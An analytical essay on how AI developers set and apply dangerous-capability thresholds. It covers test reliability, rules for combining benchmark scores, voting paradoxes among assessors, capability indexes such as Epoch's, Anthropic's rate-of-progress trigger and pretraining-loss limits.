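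The reliability formula helps explain this, because the variance between models, M, depends on which models the tester compares. In the example with 50 tasks and 2 scaffolds, M = 1 gave a reliability of 0.64. The same test would have a reliability of 0.87 for a group that ranges from very weak to very strong models, where M might be 4, and 0.30 for a group of close competitors, where M might be 0.25. Hardy and colleagues accordingly present their low figures as a description of current leaderboards and models, not as a permanent fault in the benchmarks.

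Rankings can also stay stable when many tasks are removed. Hardy and colleagues repeatedly drew 30 tasks from each of the nine benchmarks and ranked the models again. The new rankings correlated 0.976 on average with the original, and the same model came first 99 percent of the time. But with only five tasks from each benchmark, the same model came first 64 percent of the time, and the average model moved by about seven places.

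The result for 30 tasks is less impressive than it looks, because 30 tasks make up at least 60 percent of the total on four of the nine benchmarks. The smaller samples and the full leaderboard also used the same scaffolds, so any advantage a model got from its scaffold was in both rankings. The experiment does show that this leaderboard depends little on exactly which tasks it includes, as the formula predicts when scaffolds cause most of the error. A developer that already has a few dozen decent tasks would probably learn more by running its models in a third scaffold than by writing another hundred tasks.

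## Rules for combining test results into one decision

Every extra benchmark or scaffold gives a developer another score, but the developer still has to make one decision about each model. An aggregation rule turns the scores into that decision. Two developers with the same scores can reach different decisions if they use different rules.

Suppose model A scores 90, 20 and 20 on three tests of dangerous ability, and model B scores 50 on all three. The table applies the main rules to both.

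| Rule | Model A (90, 20, 20) | Model B (50, 50, 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 45 | No (43.3) | Yes (50) |
| Weighted average over 45, first test counts half | Yes (55) | Yes (50) |
| Any test over 60 | Yes | No |
| All tests over 45 | No | Yes |
| Vote by rank | Second, wins one test | First, wins two tests |
| Expert judgment over the whole record | Depends on the experts | Depends on the experts |

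The rule "any test over 60" flags only A, and "average over 45" flags only B. The result of the averaging rule also depends on the weights. If the first test has weight *w* and the other two share the rest equally, A's weighted average is 20 + 70*w*, which exceeds 45 when *w* is above about 36 percent. B's average is 50 whatever the weights.

There is more than one way to calculate an average. *OpenMHC* (Schuetz, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for health data from phones and watches, uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers and takes a root. If a model halves the usual error on one task and doubles it on another, its geometric mean error equals the usual error, while its ordinary average is 1.25 times the usual error. Models A and B have geometric means of 33 and 50, so B leads by much more than it does with the ordinary average.

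Voting by rank puts B first, but it would do so even if both models' scores were half as high.

### One strong skill or every step

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should choose how to combine their tests based on the threat. Suppose a criminal group can carry out every part of a cyberattack except finding an unknown flaw, and the first test measures the ability to find one. Model A is then the dangerous model, and its two scores of 20 are irrelevant. The any-test rule suits this threat, as does a cut-off on the first test alone.

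Suppose instead that a model attacks without human help and must complete three steps in a row. If the scores are percentage chances of completing each step, and the steps are independent, A completes the attack 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.6 percent of the time and B completes it 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 percent of the time, so B is now more than three times as likely to succeed. The all-tests rule suits this threat, but multiplying the scores is better if they do measure chances of success.

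The any-test rule can also miss a model that has a moderate chance of succeeding by each of several routes. If the three tests measure alternative routes to the same harm, A has a 94 percent chance of succeeding by at least one route and B has an 88 percent chance. A rule that flags any model scoring over 60 on any test would flag A and clear B, although the two are almost equally dangerous.

The threat also determines which tests belong in the rule. Gekker and colleagues give the example of an official who worries that software developers without security training will attack the power plant or other infrastructure where they work. These developers already know something about their target, so the official does not need to test whether a model can research a target from outside. The ability that matters is moving between computers inside the network. If the rule included a test of outside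 research and counted a model as dangerous only if it passed every test, a model that was bad at research but excellent at moving through networks would wrongly be classed as safe.

A similar choice arises within a single test. Many tests give no credit to a model that gets 90 percent of the way through a task and fails at the last step. This makes sense for a model acting alone, but a human attacker might be able to do the last step without help. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the average success rate on sub-tasks is a better measure when the main worry is a model helping a human attacker. They also point out that the danger of a model that succeeds on 5 percent of tasks depends on the threat. In their example, they set the threshold at code that spreads through the network and does damage 10 percent of the time.

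Combining results across different kinds of danger is harder. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes overall judgments about frontier AI risk as underdeveloped, and says it is especially unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. When choosing safeguards, a developer can avoid part of this problem by deciding separately for each danger.

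### How often each rule goes wrong

Suppose a developer runs ten tests with independent errors, each with a 5 percent chance of flagging a harmless model and a 90 percent chance of flagging a dangerous one. If one flag is enough to trigger safeguards, a harmless model triggers them about 40 percent of the time, as with a comparative trigger that responds to a gain on any test. If the rule requires all ten flags, it catches a dangerous model only about 35 percent of the time (0.9^10). The developer can also require a number of flags between one and ten.

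| Flags required out of ten | Harmless model triggers safeguards | Dangerous model triggers safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 9% | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 1% | nearly 100% |
| 8 | nearly 0% | 93% |
| 10 | nearly 0% | 35% |

When all ten tests measure the same ability, as the table assumes, requiring three flags works far better than requiring one or ten. But if the tests measure ten different dangerous abilities and a model has only one of them, nine of the tests will flag it no more often than they would a harmless model. A rule that requires three flags then catches the model only about 6 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for a rule that requires one. It therefore makes sense to count flags separately for each ability and let any one ability trigger its own safeguards.

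The developer can reduce the any-test rule's false alarms by raising the cut-offs. To bring the overall rate down from 40 to 5 percent, it would have to set each cut-off so high that a harmless model crosses it only 0.5 percent of the time. If scores follow bell curves, each test would then catch a dangerous model 64 percent of the time instead of 90. Repeating flagged tests with fresh questions works better. The developer would keep the original cut-offs and act only if the model crosses the same cut-off again. If the errors in the two runs are independent, the overall false alarm rate is about 2.5 percent and each test still catches a dangerous model 81 percent of the time.

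The all-tests rule needs lower cut-offs. For the rule to catch a dangerous model 90 percent of the time with ten tests, the model must cross each cut-off about 99 percent of the time. With the same bell curves, a harmless model would cross each of these lower cut-offs 27 percent of the time. It would almost never cross all ten, but a model that lacked just one of ten necessary skills would cross them all about a quarter of the time.

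Real tests are rarely independent. If a developer runs all ten in the same scaffold, a fault in the scaffold affects all ten results. The next table shows how the two extreme rules perform when the errors are correlated.

| Correlation between errors | Any-test rule: false alarms | All-tests rule: dangerous models caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 40% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 60% |
| 1 (identical) | 5% | 90% |

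Correlated errors make both rules behave more like a single test. This reduces the errors in the table but also removes the main advantage of running many tests. If each test misses a dangerous model one time in ten, all ten tests miss it once in ten billion times when their errors are independent, but once in ten when their errors are identical.

Gekker and colleagues recommend some overlap between tests, so that a model's good or bad luck on one shows up when it takes another. For this to work, the overlapping tests should have different potential sources of error. If ten sets of questions all depend on the same missing file, their results will agree but still be wrong about the model.

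### Voting cycles and Arrow's theorem

A developer that votes by rank ranks the models on each test and then combines the rankings, so it doesn't have to decide whether 10 points on a biology test are worth 10 points on a cyber test. However, the combined ranking can contradict itself. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from published results on formal logic questions, in which three models are ranked by accuracy, speed and shortness of answers.

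| Place | Accuracy | Time | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Second | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Third | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Whichever model the developer ranks first, another beats it on two of the three measures. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Gordienko and colleagues searched for combinations of measures that produce them and found cycles in 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects.

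Averaging each model's places always produces an order, but adding a model that should be irrelevant can change the order of the others. On questions about world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked third among 15 models by average place. Gordienko and colleagues then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all of them, and Claude 3 Opus dropped to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude 3 Opus by one place for speed and did not affect GPT-3.5's place.

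The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no way of combining rankings avoids all such problems. If there are at least three models and two tests, and the method has to produce a coherent overall ranking from any possible set of test rankings, it must break at least one of these conditions:

1. If every test ranks one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
2. No single test decides the overall order regardless of the others.
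3. The overall order of two models depends only on how the tests order those two, and not on any other model.

Majority voting meets all three conditions but sometimes fails to produce a coherent ranking. Averaging places always produces one but breaks the third condition.

A safety threshold based on rankings would have the same problems. Suppose a policy required safeguards for any model that won at least 70 percent of its comparisons with other models. A model that beat five of nine others would win 56 percent and would not need safeguards. If ten weak models were added and lost to it, the same model would win 79 percent and would need them.

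A fixed level avoids this because it uses information that rankings leave out. The developer can apply a rule such as "flag any model that scores over 60 on the cyber test" to each model separately, so adding other models can't change the result, and separate yes-or-no answers can't form a cycle. Arrow's theorem covers only methods that start from rankings of the models.

A capability threshold should be set on a meaningful score, and an average of test scores may not be one. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) points out that differences in scale can let one test dominate an average, and that an average rewards progress on easy tests more than progress on hard ones. For example, if all leading models score between 70 and 74 on one test and between 20 and 80 on another, the differences between their averages will come almost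 entirely from the second test.

The any-test and all-tests rules avoid this problem if each test has its own cut-off, because the developer never adds points from different tests. If the scale of one test changes, its cut-off can change with it.

### Varied tests and stable results

Zhang and Hardt also measured how easily changes that should be irrelevant could alter combined rankings. For seven benchmarks that average scores, they calculated the effect of replacing some correct answers in the answer keys with random ones. This brings the models' scores on a task closer together without changing their order on it. They looked for the combination of these changes that most disrupted the overall order. For eleven benchmarks that combine rankings, they started with the top fifth of the models and looked for weaker models whose addition would disrupt the order most.

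Benchmarks whose tasks ranked models more differently were also easier to disrupt. The correlation was 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that combine rankings. In the worst case, 54 percent of model pairs switched order on OpenLLM, whose varied tasks included mathematics, science and common sense, compared with 12 percent on SuperGLUE, whose tasks are much more alike. Zhang and Hardt concluded that benchmark designers must trade diversity against stability.

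These were deliberately bad cases. The random answers could replace about 99 percent of a task's answer key, which nearly removes the task from the benchmark. When at least half the key had to stay intact, the worst case for OpenLLM reversed 13 percent of pairs.

Gordienko and colleagues later found more order in real results than the worst cases might suggest. Across 198,702 combinations of subject, models and measures, majority voting gave a coherent ranking 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for random rankings. It did so every time when all three measures were versions of accuracy, and 81 percent of the time when one measured accuracy and the other two measured speed and length.

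The perfect result is not very surprising, because the versions of accuracy differed only in how strictly an answer had to match the expected wording. Different tests of hacking would disagree more than those versions did, though probably less than accuracy and speed do. Gordienko and colleagues also redrew the questions at random and compared the models on accuracy, time and length. Where the original ranking was coherent, the winner still beat every other model in 87 percent of the redrawn samples, and the whole ranking stayed the same in 76 percent.

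Hardy and colleagues projected that a ranking becomes more reliable when it draws on more benchmarks. This is compatible with the trade-off because they asked how much a ranking would change with another sample of similar benchmarks, while Zhang and Hardt asked how much someone could change it by choosing the most disruptive alterations. Varied tests can therefore make a ranking less subject to chance while giving a developer more room to get the result it wants by adjusting the weights. This is another reason to choose the weights before seeing the scores.

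### When assessors disagree about two conditions

Experts who read the whole record can account for things a formula would miss, such as a test that failed because of a broken tool. But if several experts judge the record, someone has to combine their opinions, and this creates a new problem when a threshold has more than one condition. Suppose three assessors read the same results, and a model reaches the threshold only if it can both plan a laboratory project and help a novice recover from mistakes.

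| | Can it plan? | Can it help with mistakes? | Has it reached the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assessor 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Assessor 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each assessor's judgments are consistent, the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Legal scholars noticed the same pattern in courts. Most judges might agree that a contract was valid, and most that the defendant's conduct would breach such a contract, while most also find the defendant not liable. With three conditions, every assessor could reject the conclusion while a majority accepted each condition.

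*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) proves that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee consistent and complete group judgments if it accepts every consistent set of individual opinions, treats all assessors alike, and treats all questions alike.

A group therefore has to give something up. It can vote on the conditions and derive the conclusion from the results, or vote only on the conclusion. It can let one person decide, much as OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its safety group's recommendations. It can also require a large majority on every question, which keeps the accepted judgments consistent but leaves some questions undecided. For the three questions in the table, the majority would have to be more than two-thirds, so three assessors would have to be unanimous.

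List and Pettit think that most groups that needed such agreement couldn't get anything done. A safety committee is in a better position because a policy can specify what happens when the committee can't agree. If the assessors cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold, the developer can apply the safeguards while it gathers more evidence.

If assessors judge independently and are equally likely to hold each of the four possible pairs of views about the conditions, the contradiction appears about 9 percent of the time with three assessors and 22 percent of the time with eleven, according to *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2002).

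Bovens and Rabinowicz calculated in *Democracy and Argument* which vote is more likely to give the right answer. The next table applies their formulas to three assessors who are each right about each condition 70 percent of the time.

| Truth about the model | Right answer | Vote on conditions is right | Vote on conclusion is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets both conditions | Safeguards | 61.5% | 48.5% |
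| Meets one condition | No safeguards | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| Meets neither | No safeguards | 95.3% | 97.7% |

Voting on the conditions catches more of the dangerous models than voting on the conclusion, but it also causes more false alarms. If each condition independently holds for one model in five, voting on the conclusion is right 93 percent of the time overall, compared with 90 percent for voting on the conditions. This agrees with Bovens and Rabinowicz, who found that voting on the conclusion can do better when there are few voters, they are not very competent, and the conclusion is rarely true.

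But overall accuracy counts a missed danger and a false alarm equally. Out of every 1,000 models in this example, voting on the conditions catches about 5 more dangerous ones and wrongly flags about 33 more harmless ones. Voting this way is better if missing a dangerous model is more than about six times as bad as a false alarm, which seems a safe assumption for biological weapons.

The result reverses when meeting either condition is enough, as with OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Suppose one assessor thinks the model meets only the first condition, another thinks it meets only the second, and the third thinks it meets neither. Voting on each condition would clear the model because majorities reject both, but voting on the conclusion would not, because two of the three assessors believe the model has reached the threshold. A cautious developer can hold both votes and apply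 the safeguards if either finds that the model has reached the threshold.

The calculations assume that an assessor who is wrong about one condition is no more likely to be wrong about the other. List notes that the two votes disagree much less often if the same assessors tend to be right about both. The calculations also assume that assessors err independently of one another, which is doubtful when they all read the same test report.

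Voting on the conditions also produces reasons that others can check. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) found that it is the best procedure for getting both the decision and the reasons right, although it isn't always easy to carry out. If a developer reports only that most of its experts thought a model was below the threshold, outsiders can't tell which condition to question.

### Recomputing the decision under other choices

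The threat narrows the choice of rule but often leaves several reasonable combinations of tests, scaffolds, weights and cut-offs. To check whether its decision depends on which combination it chooses, a developer can work out the decision for every reasonable combination and report the share that trigger safeguards.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) scored ten models on how their behaviour affects users' wellbeing, and examined how sensitive the comparisons between models were to the choice of benchmarks and their weights. For a trigger decision, the developer would instead check whether one model stays on the same side of a threshold when the benchmarks and weights change.

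Suppose a model scores 66 on written biology questions and 50 on laboratory troubleshooting in one scaffold, and 68 and 55 in another. The developer thinks it would be reasonable to weight the two tests equally or count troubleshooting twice, and to set the cut-off at either 55 or 60.

| Scaffold | Weights | Combined score | Over 55? | Over 60? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Equal | 58.0 | Yes | No |
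| First | Troubleshooting twice | 55.3 | Yes | No |
| Second | Equal | 61.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Troubleshooting twice | 59.3 | Yes | No |

Five of the eight combinations, or 63 percent, trigger safeguards. The table is more useful than this percentage because it shows that the cut-off matters most. The model needs safeguards in all four cases with a cut-off of 55, but in only one of four with a cut-off of 60. The developer should therefore look for better evidence about the cut-off, perhaps by giving the same tests to experts, before it spends time on the weights. If all eight combinations had given the same result, the developer could have left these choices unsettled.

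The percentage counts all combinations equally, although some may be much better supported than others, and it depends on what the developer puts on the list. It therefore isn't the probability that the model is dangerous. With the same model scores, adding a cut-off of 50 to the example would raise the percentage to 75 percent (9 out of 12), while adding a cut-off of 65 instead would lower it to 42 percent (5 out of 12).

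Some items may not belong on the list. The first scaffold in the example is arguably not a reasonable choice, because attackers can pick the best one. Without it, three of the remaining four combinations trigger safeguards. If the threat requires success at every step, the developer also shouldn't include an average that lets a high score on one step make up for failure on another.

The developer should also decide in advance what to do when the results are mixed. It could apply safeguards if any combination of testing choices triggers them, but with enough combinations, at least one nearly always will. It could require a majority, but then adding several similar versions of a choice that produces reassuring results would change the decision. A sensible compromise would be to apply temporary safeguards while it investigates the choice that divides the results.

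Random error needs a separate check because all eight combinations use the same few scores, so one unlucky run would affect many of them. Redrawing the questions, as Gordienko and colleagues did, shows how much the result depends on which questions were used. Fresh questions would give even better evidence.

Even unanimous results can be wrong if every combination on the list has the same weakness. For example, if the testers never found good prompts for the model, every combination will underestimate its capabilities. Recomputing the decision from existing scores therefore can't replace the safety margin in the EU's Code of Practice, which also has to cover improvements after the assessment.

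The hardest limit to overcome is that someone has to choose the list of options, and it will usually be the developer. The developer can make a decision look secure, possibly without meaning to, by leaving out every option that would change it. Its earlier choices, such as which threat scenarios to consider, also affect the list, because the tests for a missing scenario will be missing too. OpenAI consults outside experts on its scenarios, but Stelling and colleagues point out that only its internal safety group approves them, with no independent validation.

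Gekker and colleagues want experts to argue about thresholds while they are designing the tests, because disputes do more damage once results are in. Outside evaluators could likewise add options to the list before testing begins, and the developer could publish its reasons for rejecting any of them. If it also published the individual scores, anyone could recompute the decision using an option the developer left out, though it may have good security reasons to withhold some results on dangerous abilities.

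## Thresholds set on a general capability index or a rate of progress

A developer that distrusts any short list of tests can set its threshold on a capability index, a single number estimated from as many benchmarks as possible. The best-known public example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, computes from 41 benchmarks. A policy could set a threshold on the level of the index or on how fast it rises.

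### How the index combines benchmarks

The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model therefore scores close to zero on benchmarks far above its ability, close to 100 percent on those far below it, and 50 percent where ability equals difficulty. The steeper the slope, the more a small gain in ability raises the score.

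Suppose a model has an ability of 2, and two mathematics benchmarks have difficulties of 1 and 3 and slopes of 1.5. The model should score σ(1.5), or 82 percent, on the easier one and σ(−1.5), or 18 percent, on the harder one. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* reports scores close to this pattern for GPT-5 mini at medium effort, with 78 percent on a mock version of a school mathematics competition and 19 percent on FrontierMath, a far harder test.

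A computer estimates the unknown abilities and difficulties together by searching for the values that best fit all the scores. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. In the example, given the slopes, the gap between 82 and 18 percent implies that the second benchmark is 2 units harder than the first. If an older model scores 50 percent on the first benchmark and a newer one scores 50 percent on the second, the newer model is 2 units more capable, even though the two were never tested on the same benchmark. Ho and colleagues estimated their values from 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

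The units are arbitrary. The predicted scores don't change if the same amount is added to every ability and difficulty, or if all of these are doubled and the slopes are halved. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Choosing another anchor would change the numbers, much like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but the order of the models and the relative sizes of the gaps between them would stay the same, apart from small effects of a penalty that the fitting method puts on large values. On Epoch AI's public scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

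Changing the data could matter more than changing the anchor. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, but varying this rule changed their results very little. Their predictions also fitted the real scores fairly well, accounting for an average of 81 percent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

The exceptions show that a single number leaves out models' particular strengths and weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software fixing, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. Interactions like these between model and benchmark make rankings unstable. The index averages over them, but anyone who uses a model still benefits from its particular strengths.

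### A threshold on the level of the index

Suppose a policy required stronger safeguards at an index of 155. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro an index of 154.0, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The model's developer could not say with confidence whether it had reached the threshold.

More benchmark results would narrow the interval, but they would also move the scale a little. Epoch AI fits all the values together, so a model's index may shift slightly when new models and benchmarks are added, even if its own scores have not changed. A model at 154.8 could cross the threshold without anyone testing it again. A developer could prevent this by freezing the set of models and benchmarks, but new models would eventually saturate the frozen benchmarks.

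It is also hard to justify 155 over 145 or 165. Epoch AI calls absolute values of the index meaningless by themselves. Ho and colleagues offer one translation, into METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes at a given success rate. On their original scale,

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58).

The formula accounts for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. By this formula, a difference of 0.2 in ability, roughly the spread of the ten best models at the time, corresponds to tasks about twice as long.

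Task lengths on benchmarks can be a poor guide to real work, though. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates derived from the index with task lengths that OpenAI and Google had reported from internal work. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The two kinds of task differ, so this doesn't prove that the formula is wrong about benchmarks. But capability thresholds usually describe what a model can do in real-world work, which is messier.

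Like any combined score, a general index can understate a specialised model's dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low values despite being very capable in their own field. It publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cyber. The cyber index uses many benchmarks that are not part of the general index, and would be a better basis for a threshold about hacking. However, a model gets an index for a field only if it scores between 5 and 95 percent on at least two of that field's benchmarks, so a model that scored above 95 percent on all the cyber benchmarks would have no cyber index until somebody added harder benchmarks.

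In return, a public index gives a developer less room to pick flattering tests. Epoch AI runs many evaluations itself and collects others from independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not those results favor the developer. Developers can still train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. On balance, the level of a general index seems suitable for deciding when to start testing for particular dangers, which is how Magic used its programming score.

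### A doubled rate of progress

Anthropic has no threshold on the level of an index, but a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress can meet its threshold for automated research even if models cannot yet replace its research staff. For this to happen, Anthropic must observe or expect progress in aggregate capabilities at twice the baseline rate. It must also be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for much of the doubling, rather than more staff, more computing power or generally higher productivity. Finally, even greater acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

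The policy illustrates "double the rate" with a year in which computing power grows threefold and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as effective. Together they amount to a 9-fold increase in effective scale. Double the rate means two such years of progress in one, which is 9 × 9 = 81-fold, not 18-fold. In general, a year at *r* times the normal rate multiplies effective scale by 9^*r*:

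| Rate compared with normal | Increase in effective scale in one year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9-fold |
| 1.5 | 27-fold |
| 1.9 | 65-fold |
| 2 | 81-fold |

Anthropic adds that this is different from doubling its researchers' productivity. Twice as much research input may produce less than twice as much progress, for instance because the available computing power still limits how soon experiments can run.

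The policy does not name a measure of aggregate capabilities, but Anthropic has its own version of Epoch AI's index, which METR used to study the company's progress. According to *Epoch AI*, an online reference entry about the organisation, Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models have scores on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so the link between them is weak and Anthropic's values are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Private tests are harder for competitors to train for, but they prevent outsiders from recomputing the slope.

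Comparing two rates has an advantage over setting a level, because the result doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of anchor. If the index rose 13 points a year and now rises 26, the rate has doubled, and it would still have doubled if every value were 50 points higher or the units were half as large. Similarly, the doubling time of METR's time horizons isn't affected if all the horizons are too long by the same factor. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation.

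An error that grows with task difficulty doesn't cancel out. METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test this. The choice of scale also affects whether progress seems to accelerate. A horizon that doubles every four months would seem to accelerate forever if plotted in hours, because it gains more hours each year than the year before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses the logarithm of the time horizon, so steady doubling appears as a straight line.

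### Which benchmarks and which years

Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on coding benchmarks and on everything else. They now gain 25 a year on coding and still 10 elsewhere. If the index is roughly an average and coding makes up a share *w* of it, the new rate is

25*w* + 10(1 − *w*) = 10 + 15*w*.

The rate has doubled only if *w* is at least two-thirds. An index that is half coding shows a 1.75-fold acceleration, and one that is three-quarters coding shows a 2.1-fold acceleration. Coding probably matters most for automating AI research, which is a reason to give it extra weight, but a company that wants to measure aggregate capabilities has a reason to give it less.

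New benchmarks can also change the estimated rate of progress. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them. If so, later results could lower the estimated abilities of the newest models, and an apparent acceleration could shrink after a company had acted on it.

The baseline period can matter just as much. Suppose the index rises by 5 points a year for two years, by 10 a year for the next two, and by 16 in the latest year.

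| Baseline | Normal gain per year | Latest year compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| First two years | 5 | 3.2 times |
| All four earlier years | 7.5 | 2.1 times |
| Third and fourth years | 10 | 1.6 times |

Anthropic's wording limits the choice of baseline. The new rate must be double both the rate the company would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three model generations. If the third and fourth years cover three generations, Anthropic would have to use the last row, and the threshold would not be met. But if AI had already contributed significantly to research in those years, Anthropic would have to use the first two years as the baseline, and the threshold would be met easily, provided the other conditions held. AI took over research tasks gradually, so there may be no clear date when its contribution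 became significant.

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. METR's time horizons showed an acceleration of only 40 percent, beginning in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. A company that used the years before 2024 as its baseline would therefore have seen the rate of progress on Epoch's index nearly double, and automated research would not have been needed to explain it.

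The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, points out that the 2024 break came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of progress also roughly doubled. Anthropic's current rate is therefore about twice its own past rate, but the increase is much smaller when measured against the fastest rate any company had sustained, because OpenAI had already sped up by a similar factor. The policy's phrase "we've observed" could support either comparison. The blogger suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI, which would explain the second break without automated research.

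Even with one company and one index, the estimated acceleration depends on which models go into the trend line. METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's index had accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025, but called the cause uncertain (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew the graph using only the largest family of models at each date. The data then fitted quite well with a single jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. A few data points cannot easily distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting increase in slope. By the policy's own illustration, a 1.63-fold acceleration corresponds to a 36-fold increase in effective scale per year, and a 1.9-fold acceleration to a 65-fold increase.

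A threshold set on a rate of progress therefore avoids the arbitrary anchor but requires choosing a baseline. Before the next results come in, Anthropic could make the rule much firmer by publishing which benchmarks, models and baseline years it will use. It would still have to judge what caused an acceleration, though the policy requires only that automation be a plausible cause, which is a fairly low standard.

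### Pretraining loss as a common limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a measure in November 2026 that needs no benchmark tasks at all. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

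where N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, in this case 2, so the loss is also known as log-perplexity. Lower is better for both.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI methods merely harness intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. Predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it well, and Pachocki considers progress in compression the key to understanding advances in AI. He published OpenAI's measurements even though competitors can use them to see where the company stands.

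He proposes that developers adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). They would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Extrapolating from recent progress, he expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he writes that he doesn't know what they will be. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss in this range corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about one half.

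Loss avoids several of the problems that make benchmark rankings unstable. A developer can measure it without a scaffold, tools or an AI judge, and before the training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and he published Anthropic's own loss curve in return.

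### What the sevenfold acceleration means

OpenAI measured the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same unseen text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other reasonable fits give between four and ten times, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

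The baseline explains part of this result too. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If the loss falls by 0.022 in each of two years and by 0.156 in the third, the average is 0.067 a year, and the third year is only 2.3 times as fast as that average. Anthropic's loss gives gw's explanation some support. METR thinks it has also fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

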